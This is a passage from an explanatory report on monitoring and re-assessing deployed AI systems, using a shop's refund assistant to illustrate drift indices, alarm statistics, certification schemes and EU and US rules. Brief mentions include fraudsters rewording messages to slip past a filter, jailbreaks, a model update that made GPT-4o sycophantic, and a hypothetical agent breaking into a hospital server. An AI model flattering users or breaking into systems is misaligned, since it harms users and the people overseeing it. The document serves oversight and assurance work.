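The products add up to about 0.23. No product can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel out a fall in another. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and anything higher indicates a substantial change. The shop should therefore investigate.

The rule of thumb is arbitrary. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) notes that people apply it without considering how often it raises false alarms or misses real changes. Potgieter and colleagues found that it signals a change too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones. If the shop compared only 40 messages with its March shares, the index would exceed 0.10 roughly 15% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 100,000 messages, the share of high scores could rise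 from 10% to 13%, or 3,000 extra messages, while the index stayed near 0.01. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty at one of the two dates, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out.

Even a reliable index would measure only the inputs. If the shop sells a bad batch of heaters, hundreds of honest customers might angrily demand refunds in messages that look a bit like fraud. The index would rise, but the filter may still catch 90% of the real fraud. Conversely, if 1% of messages are fraudulent and the fraudsters find a wording that moves all their messages from the high bin to the low one, the filter misses every fraud while the index is only 0.001.

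Hospital data show the first of these patterns. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift test detected the new disease after a delay, but the AI system that read the X-rays recognised 14 conditions about as well as before, on average. They suggest using drift as a reason to measure performance again, especially where correct answers are slow or expensive to get. At the shop, an index of 0.23 would be a good reason to run the seeded tests early.

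Averages can also hide a failure. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for single conditions were more sensitive. If the shop's filter misses 10% of fraud in English and 60% in Polish, and one fraud in twenty is in Polish, the overall miss rate is only 12.5%. The shop has to report the two languages separately to see the problem, so it needs enough tests in each.

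### How many tests are enough

Suppose the shop buys a better filter, which misses 2% of fraudulent requests, and wants to notice if that rises to 5%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of its online statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of tests:

*n* ≥ [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

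The two miss rates are *p*₀ = 0.02 and *p*₁ = 0.05. The normal distribution gives *z*₁ = 1.645 for the 5% false-alarm rate and *z*₂ = 0.842 for the 80% chance of detection. With these values, the shop needs about 190 seeded tests. The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the number needed when events are rare, and the handbook's correction raises it to about 224. Smaller changes take far more tests to detect, and the shop would need about 1,400 to catch a rise from 2% to 3%.

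As in the trial of version 13, real traffic contains too few frauds to replace such tests. Even using all 400 of its daily refund requests, the shop would wait about a month for 190 frauds, and someone would still have to identify them. Rarer harms would take much longer. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the shop would need about 19 million requests to get 190 harmful ones, which would take 130 years. The largest AI companies have that much traffic, but they can't have people read 19 million conversations. If they use a filter to pick out the suspicious ones, they won't see the harmful requests that the filter misses, which are the ones they want to count.

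False alarms are also a bigger problem when harm is rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that wrongly flags only one harmless request in 1,000 still flags about 100 harmless requests for every harmful request it receives.

### Weekly tests and false alarms

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test. If the shop runs 52 independent weekly tests at that level and the filter never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the average number is 2.6. The shop could make each weekly test strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%, but it would then need about 420 seeded tests a week instead of 190.

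A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart gets more out of fewer tests. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* explains the difference from an ordinary (Shewhart) control chart, on which each point reflects one sample. Each point on a CUSUM chart uses all the samples so far. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the rule, which dates from 1954:

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − *μ*₀ − *K*)

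*X*ᵢ is this week's result, *μ*₀ is the normal result, and *K* is an allowance for chance. An alarm sounds when *U* reaches a threshold, which the operator chooses according to how long the chart should run, on average, before a false alarm.

If the shop runs 100 seeded tests a week and normally sees two misses, it might choose an allowance of one and a threshold of five. Each week it adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts three, the usual two plus the allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero. Misses of 2, 4, 5, 3 and 5 give totals of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week, although no single week looked very bad.

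With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once in four years. If the miss rate doubles to 4%, the chart detects the rise after about five weeks on average. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm in any week with seven or more misses, gives a false alarm about once in five years but takes more than nine weeks to detect the same rise. Both rules raise an alarm in the first week when a filter breaks completely, so the running total is mainly useful for slow decline. In a small simulation of gradual drift, *GeomHerd* (2026) found a similar advantage, with a median delay of 28 steps for CUSUM and 49 for an ordinary chart at about the same false-alarm rate.

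Choosing a better measure can reduce detection delay more than choosing a better alarm rule. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested detectors for the point where a model's text starts to contain invented facts. Replacing a simple score with a better one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and then replacing a plain threshold with the CUSUM alarm rule shortened it by another 4.5.

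The thresholds also have to suit the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for deteriorating conversations on one model, GPT-4o mini, and applied them unchanged to two others. The CUSUM rule caught six of 18 deteriorating conversations with one model and one of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold caught 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised false alarms in six and three of the 12 stable conversations. The shop should therefore recheck its alarm settings when the supplier replaces the model, as it should any other evidence that depends on the model. The study also found a problem that tuning alone doesn't solve. Some conversations began to deteriorate at the first turn, so the period meant to define normal behaviour already contained the decline.

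### Tests that allow repeated looks

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If someone checks the results every morning and stops when they look bad, the sample size depends on the data. "Anytime-valid" tests remain valid under this kind of repeated checking, and one way to build them resembles a series of bets.

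The shop starts with a score of 1. After each seeded test, it multiplies the score by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 if the filter missed the fraud, and by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97 if the filter caught it. If the true miss rate is 2%, these factors average exactly 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the shop checks it. If the true miss rate is 5%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 200 tests on average.

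This works well for a control that was bad from the start. But if the filter works properly for the first 1,000 tests, the score will typically have dropped to a few millionths. When the filter then breaks, the shop may need 900 more tests before the score reaches 20. Methods for detecting a change therefore restart the score at intervals, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does for models that predict loan defaults. CUSUM has a restart built in, because its total can't fall below zero. Because of this restart, a CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

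Researchers have also begun to use anytime-valid tests within single tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and colleagues in which a checker scores a model's work after every step, and an alarm sounds once the scores closely enough resemble those of past failures. The strict guarantee requires knowing exactly how scores are distributed in good and bad runs. In practice, developers estimate these distributions from examples, which weakens the guarantee.

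All the calculations so far assume that test results are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption often fails for deployed language models, because users react to earlier answers, data sources change, and one interaction influences the next. Results from separate, varied planted requests are closer to independent than results from live conversations.

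### The value of checking more often

If a control is equally likely to fail at any time between two checks *T* days apart, and the next check is certain to catch the failure, the average detection delay is *T*/2 days. That is about six months for yearly checks, 15 days for monthly ones, and 12 hours for daily ones. Moving from yearly to monthly checks cuts the average delay by more than five months, while moving from monthly to daily cuts it by only about two more weeks. Whether those two weeks justify the extra checks depends on how much harm the failure does per day.

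Few checks are certain to catch a failure. If each one catches it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average delay becomes *T*(1/*q* − 1/2), because every check that misses it adds a full interval. A weekly check that catches the failure one time in ten takes nine and a half weeks on average, while a monthly check that catches it nine times in ten takes less than three weeks. Running a check more often shortens the delay only if the check can detect the failure.

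Changes to a system cause many control failures, so these failures don't happen at random moments. Suppose a company makes 50 changes to its system in a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking a particular control. The control has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving all of them, and so a 64% chance of breaking. If the company retests the control after every change, and each retest has a 90% chance of catching a break, the chance that some break goes unnoticed falls from 64% to about 10%.

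The 2% figure and the inputs to the other examples are invented. Real changes differ greatly in risk, and several may break a control for the same reason.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Srivastava splits the chance of containing a failure into the chances that the monitor detects it, that someone then intervenes in time, and that the intervention works. If a monitor detects 90% of failures, staff intervene in time on half of those, and the intervention works in 80% of these cases, they contain 36% of failures. A perfect monitor would raise this to 40%, whereas staff who always intervened in time would double it to 72%.

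*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into practice in running systems. It found many ways to detect drift and keep records, but few that connected live warnings to people accountable for responding.

Each alarm therefore needs a named owner, a deadline, and a power to restrict or stop the system that the owner can use without asking first. For the shop, this might look as follows:

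| Alarm | Owner | Deadline | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server pays a refund above $500, or hourly refunds exceed $5,000 | Engineer on call | 15 minutes | Turn off the refund tool |
| CUSUM total reaches five | Support manager | One working day | Send every refund to staff for approval |
| Stability index exceeds 0.10 | Fraud analyst | One week | Order an early round of seeded tests, and pause new features until it is done |

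The responses differ because some alarms are stronger evidence of harm than others. A refund above $500 proves that the limit has failed, while a high index might mean only that some heaters have broken. Ratiu and colleagues list a similar range of responses for carmakers, including lower speeds, limits on where the cars may drive and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. Xie adds that after a real change in behaviour, a company may have to suspend its old statistical guarantees and rebuild them from new data.

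Detection deadlines have to be short enough for staff to respond before the harm is done. An assistant that can pay out $5,000 an hour can lose $40,000 overnight, so a daily report is too slow, however accurate it is. Srivastava treats having more warnings than reviewers can handle as a separate problem to escalate, because a signal isn't being monitored if nobody reads it. The shop could raise its thresholds to get fewer warnings, but it would then detect real failures later.

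The shop can test its response by setting off an alarm on purpose and timing how long people take to act. In Srivastava's invented example of a refund agent, people acted within the agreed time in all ten drills. With only ten drills, the true success rate could still be as low as 69% at 95% confidence. Some drills should take place at night, when the engineer on call may be unable to act because only the finance director has the password for the refund tool.

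## Certification schemes that retest: ETSI continuous auditing, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The shop's staff can learn from alarms and drills whether their controls still work. A retail chain considering buying the assistant can't see those results, so it may ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. Several schemes now include some retesting, but what they retest varies a lot. One auditor may return every year to check that the shop still reviews its risks, while another may test the assistant with new attacks every three months.

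### ETSI's method step by step

ETSI (2026) announced its specification TS 104 008 on 27 January 2026, arguing that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing. Its method takes automatic measurements between audits to keep a "conformity status" up to date. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes the same method and puts the usual gap between audits at six to twelve months. The EU AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but ETSI expects that future European standards probably will.

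The specification compares its steps with those of an ordinary audit under ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems:

| Step | Continuous auditing | Ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The company keeps a standing list of the laws, standards and policies that apply to the system | Auditors identify the requirements once, for this audit |
| Operationalisation | The company turns the requirements into metrics, limits and a schedule that software can read | Auditors plan their work around the main risks |
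| Evidence gathering | Software collects logs, model files and test results | Auditors interview people, observe them and read documents |
| Automated analysis | Software compares each result with its limit | Auditors judge the evidence |
| Status updates | Each cycle produces a report and may change the status | Auditors write one report at the end |
| Follow-up | The next measurements show whether a repair worked | Auditors check the repair separately |

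Operationalisation requires most of the human judgement. The company names the qualities that matter, such as privacy or robustness, and lists the risks to each. It then writes a requirement for each risk, chooses a metric and describes how to measure it. The company must also state how often to test each requirement and justify each limit by how people will use the system. Stakeholders (anyone with an interest in the system) approve the resulting document at the start and again only after significant changes.

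A new cycle can start on schedule, after a system update, or in response to a warning such as data drift. ETSI calls for an assessment whenever a company deploys a new model. The shop should also run one whenever it changes the filter threshold, since restoring the old threshold let more fraud through even though the model hadn't changed.

The method also covers components the shop rents, such as the model. The shop's software could query the model supplier's latest assessment and include the result in its own. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". It would be useful if the supplier updated the model without renaming it. But the supplier's assessment covers its own requirements, which probably don't include preventing fraudulent refunds.

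### Self-assessment, outside assessment and certification

The report from each cycle can be used in three ways. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and its evidence, possibly through a live data connection, and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the output of a self-assessment or third-party assessment and issues or revokes a certificate. ETSI imagines a "living certificate" that the certifier's software could renew or revoke as new data arrive.

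The provider is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certifier for applying the agreed rules correctly. If a fault in the shop's software dropped every message in Polish, the certifier's software could still process the remaining messages correctly and renew the certificate. Ordinary auditors also depend on what a company shows them, but they can go to the support desk and ask for a record that nobody prepared for them. A certifier that relies on a data feed needs a similar check, such as occasionally comparing the feed with the data on the shop's own server.

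### A leak rate of 0.3%

The specification's annex works through two invented examples. In the first, a company called ACME has an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Names, email addresses or phone numbers could end up in the assistant's answers or logs, so ACME requires that no readable personal data appear in either. Its metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and its limit is 0.5%. The scanner uses a trained model to find names and pattern matching to find email addresses and phone numbers. ACME runs it weekly and at every deployment. For July 2025 it measures 0.3%, so the system is "conformant".

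ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But scanners also miss leaks, which makes the measured rate too low. If the scanner catches a share *s* of the leaks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean items, the measured rate *m* depends on the true rate *p*:

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

A measured leak rate of 0.3% isn't enough to tell whether ACME passes, because it can correspond to different true rates depending on the scanner's accuracy. If the scanner catches half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is above the limit. Without false alarms, ACME passes only if the scanner catches at least 60% of leaks. If the scanner catches half of all leaks but also flags one clean item in 1,000, the true rate is 0.4% and ACME passes.

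ETSI's rules partly address this. They require a company to identify the known sources of uncertainty in its measurements, including any AI inside the measuring tool, and ACME's scanner contains a trained model. Yet the example report gives 0.3% without stating any uncertainty. ACME could use seeded tests to estimate how many leaks the scanner misses. If it planted 50 leaks and the scanner found 40, ACME could be confident that the scanner catches more than 60% of leaks like those. With no false alarms, its best estimate of the true rate would be just under 0.4%.

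Sample size also matters. If the 0.3% came from three flagged items among 1,000, the rate of detectable leaks could still be almost 0.8% at 95% confidence. Under Srivastava's rule for test results, the claim would be unresolved.

Even an exact leak rate would be a poor measure of harm. A reply that contains one phone number counts as much as one that lists the addresses of a hundred customers. ACME could also halve its rate by logging twice as many harmless events, even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

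### A stability index of 0.27

The second example is about quality more than safety. Another ACME company forecasts next week's sales for an online retailer. If shoppers' habits change, the retailer could have too much or too little stock. Every day, software compares live data with the training data using the population stability index. In early August 2025 the index stays above its limit of 0.20 for three days and reaches 0.27, so the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)". ACME has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales its inputs.

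The system responds quickly here, and a yearly audit would probably have missed the whole episode. But the forecasts may have been fine. An index that compares live inputs with the training data can rise while the system works as well as before, as Kore and colleagues found with chest X-rays. The planned repair, retraining on recent data, should lower the index almost automatically, even if the forecasts get no better. ACME could compare its forecasts with actual sales, which it will know a week later.

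The metric also doesn't match the requirement that ACME detect and address significant drift. It measures only whether drift exists, so ACME fails even though it detected the drift and has a plan to address it. The number of days between the first warning and a working repair would be a better measure, because it wouldn't penalise a company for detecting drift.

### Who sets the limits

In all three paths, the company under assessment leads the work of turning requirements into measurable tests and limits. ACME's own engineers, for example, decided that a leak rate below 0.5% was acceptable. An outside auditor may check or formally accept this limit, but in self-assessment the company sets the limit, takes the measurement and declares that it has passed. Customers whose phone numbers could leak might prefer a lower limit. Under ETSI's documentation plan, they get a public summary, while the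 certification body also gets the test protocols, results and logs.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, could remove some of these choices from companies. ETSI expects that they may set specific test methods and limits, and ranks them above company policy but below the law. Until the standards set those limits, a buyer has to ask for the limit and the reasons for it as well as the status.

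A green status means only that the listed risks are within their limits. ETSI admits a source of requirements only if a company can derive measurements from it and audit parts of it continuously, so some requirements never become metrics. The assessment also leaves out risks that the company has decided to accept instead of reduce, and risks that nobody has thought of, such as stalkers using the shop's order lookup to find other customers' addresses.

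People can sometimes notice what a metric leaves out. In an interview, the shop's employee might admit that she approves everything after six o'clock because the queue is too long. Expert testers felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was "slightly off". ETSI's automated steps have no obvious place for this kind of evidence. Planted frauds could measure the employee's attention once somebody suspected a problem, but no threshold can settle whether the shop should let an AI system pay refunds at all.

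Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, ran a small early trial of the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. The system was trained on ROCO, a radiology dataset. They used part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from IG-NB, an association of German bodies that certify such devices. This proof of concept illustrates how to turn questions written for human assessors into measurements. Testing whether continuous auditing catches problems that a yearly audit misses would require running both on the same systems in real use.

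### Certificates for organisations, controls and agents

Three better-known schemes cover different things from ETSI's method and from each other. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant examines a service company's controls under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents.

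| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Period covered | Checks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | Three years | Surveillance audits, about one a year |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the controls | One date | None |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design and operation of the controls | A past period | The examination covers the whole period |
| AIUC-1 | The AI agent that the company submits, and the policies around it | 12 months | Technical tests at least every three months |

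In the example timeline of StartISO's *Module 5*, a course on ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation gets its certificate in May 2025. Auditors return in March 2026 and March 2027, then reassess the organisation in April 2028, just before the certificate expires. They can suspend the certificate during this period for major failures or lack of cooperation. These audits examine the management system, including whether the shop assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. The shop could do all of this well and still have a model that refuses only half of the fraudulent requests it receives, at least until its own procedures uncover the problem.

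A SOC 2 Type I report covers a single date, while a Type II report covers a period. Suppose an engineer raises the shop's $500 refund limit to $5,000 in June and restores it a week later. Type I reports dated 3 March and 1 September can't reveal this. A Type II report for March to August might, if the auditor reads the server's change log or happens to sample that week. DuploCloud, a software company, has both a Type II report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*.

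A Type II report is good evidence that a control operated, but the period it covers is over by the time anyone reads it. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that such a report also doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

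### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

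1. The company chooses which agents to submit, and AIUC looks for gaps in their controls and documents.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios and looks for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful answers.
4. The auditor examines the evidence against the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that makes customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Some requirements also specify what to test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests for harmful answers, including bias, deception and bad high-risk advice, and for answers outside the agent's intended scope. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on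 real incidents.

For the shop, quarterly testing is much closer to the test of 3 March than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2. If each test is certain to catch a failure, moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts the average detection delay from six months to six weeks. That is a large gain, but a company that changes its system 50 times a year still makes about 12 changes between tests, so quarterly tests would work best alongside the company's own retests after each change.

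The wording of a certificate also depends on the company's choices. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. Zeltser notes that in some areas, including safety, documents alone can satisfy a requirement that calls for judgement.

Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance the certificates make possible. It also accredits the auditors, whom the certified companies choose. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insured agents that fail, so they have a reason to test strictly. That is a fair answer, but its strength depends on how much of the loss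 AIUC itself would bear, and it doesn't apply to certified agents that AIUC doesn't insure.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

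The two parts complement each other. A Type II examination might find that someone raised the shop's refund limit for a week in June, which a test of the agent in September would miss. The agent test might find that the model has started to go along with fraudsters, which an accountant would be unlikely to notice from the approval records. But "comprehensive" seems too strong a word for any review in which the company chooses the agent and the scope.

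Desai, whose firm sells these audits, welcomes the offering but warns that better methods don't guarantee credible results. She also writes that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it evaluates. By that standard, AIUC deserves some scrutiny, because its staff help companies close gaps and then test the same agents. The separate auditor reduces this problem, but it only reviews the evidence and leaves the technical testing to AIUC.

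Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The retail chain could compare the answers with the shop's current control bundle. If AIUC last tested version 12 and the shop now runs version 13, the chain should ask for the shop's own test results for the new model and filter.

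## When laws, companies and auditors require a new assessment

The retail chain can refuse to buy the shop's assistant until it sees new test results. Most people affected by an AI system's mistakes don't have that power, so they depend on laws, company policies or auditors to require new tests. A rule can set a date for the next assessment, or it can require one after a change or an incident. Dates are easy to enforce, but a system may change the day after an assessment. A change is a better reason to retest, though somebody has to decide which changes count. Incidents are hard to dispute, but retesting after one comes too late to prevent the harm it caused.

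### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI in some products that other EU laws already regulate, and AI for listed stand-alone uses in fields such as biometrics, education and employment. The shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. But if the shop also built a system to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk, and the shop would have to assess it against the Act's requirements before using it.

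The shop would need a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definition. A change counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For the ranking system, this might give the following answers:

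| What happens | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The shop corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | No, because compliance is unaffected |
| The shop installs a new model that makes many more errors | Yes, because accuracy is one of the requirements |
| The shop starts using the rankings to decide whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is different |
| The system keeps learning, within limits that the shop documented at the start | No |
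| Applicants find out which phrases raise their rank | No, because the system itself hasn't changed |

Providers have to test a new model to find out whether it makes more errors, so careful ones do much of the work of a new assessment before they know whether the Act requires one. Others may decide without testing that nothing important has changed, and for an employment system no outside body checks that decision beforehand.

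The exemption for learning systems covers only changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation, including changes to the system's performance. "The system will learn from managers' choices" probably isn't enough, because it doesn't say how performance will change. A better plan might state that accuracy will stay above 90% and that the shop will check this every month. Such a plan is useful only if the shop can keep the system within those limits. The Oxford group acknowledged that this problem has not yet been solved.

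Applicants who learn the right phrases, like the fraudsters who found new wordings to get past the shop's filter, can make a system fail even though it hasn't changed. The definition covers only changes to the system, so the Act relies on other rules to catch these failures.

### Certificates, monitoring and incidents

Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. The certificate lasts at most five years for AI covered by EU product laws and at most four for the listed stand-alone uses, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the EU AI Act. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

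However, for most of the listed uses, all except biometrics, providers assess themselves, so there is no certificate to expire. If the shop never substantially modifies its ranking system, it could rely on the first assessment for ten years. The European Commission can move these uses to outside assessment, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

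Post-market monitoring is supposed to cover the time between assessments. The provider has to collect and review experience from the system's use to see when the system needs immediate correction. The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules with a template for the monitoring plan. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, instead calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Until then, companies have to work out for themselves how much monitoring is enough.

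Providers also have to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, so a ranking system that illegally rejected women would probably qualify. Reporting an incident doesn't automatically trigger a new conformity assessment, but the repair might if it is a substantial modification.

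None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the requirements for stand-alone uses would have started. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A private company's system that is already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from redoing old work, but gives them a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer.

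The Omnibus may help companies that rent their models from a supplier. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The text doesn't mention notice of updates, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed why the provider should ask for it.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

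The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers of the most powerful ones can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, scheduled dates, changes and incidents can each prompt a new assessment.

A developer that signs the chapter reports on a model's risks and safeguards when it releases the model. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, though it can skip this in some cases, such as when the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed.

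That exception makes sense only if the developer takes the other duty seriously. Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak but the model hasn't changed, so the six-monthly update isn't due. The jailbreak still undermines the argument that the model's safeguards are strong enough. The developer has to notice this itself and should then update the report.

The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. Early reports will often be incomplete, but authorities need to hear quickly about harm that might spread.

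### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

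The law also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a rule that applied only from public release would not cover those stronger models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's reporting rule requires a company to rerun its tests. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's server, the company would have to tell the state within days, but its latest test results could still predate the break-in.

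Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits.

A yearly audit can miss several model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an audit completed in June would have covered none of them. Assessing the latest model requires a newer test. Yearly audits may still be useful for checking how a company decides whether a model is ready, because those procedures change more slowly than the models.

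### Triggers in company frameworks

Leading developers also have their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the latest report's analysis. Regular reports help with gradual changes that nobody would consider a new release, and the early updates help with sudden ones.

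The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties new assessments more to changes. It calls for a review of new frontier models, and of existing models if the conditions of use change so much that an earlier report no longer reasonably applies, for example if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights. This is a form of change-impact analysis, because the company has to work out what the old evidence depended on. Smaller updates need a review if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

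That last condition would probably have missed the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released about ten days after publishing the framework. The update made the model more sycophantic, but not much more capable. Missing it isn't necessarily a flaw in the framework, which concentrates on severe harms such as help with biological weapons. But a company also needs triggers for ordinary failures, which are much more common.

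In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions call for regular evaluation but omit these figures. A fixed multiple of computing power may be a poor guide to when a new evaluation is needed, since better training methods can improve a model without more computing power. But an outsider could check whether the company had kept to the old figures, and "regular" evaluation is much harder to check. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case similarly complained that it didn't specify any events that would trigger a new evaluation.

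A company can rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics later cited this when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". California's SB 53 limits this freedom a little, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, and the developer has to publish and justify any material change. But the company still chooses what to promise, and it can make its promises vague enough that they are hard to break.

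### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside auditors need to decide both how often and how closely to look. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a review lasting a few weeks (AAL-1) to continuous verification (AAL-4). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept without checking.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for AAL-2 in the near term. It requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

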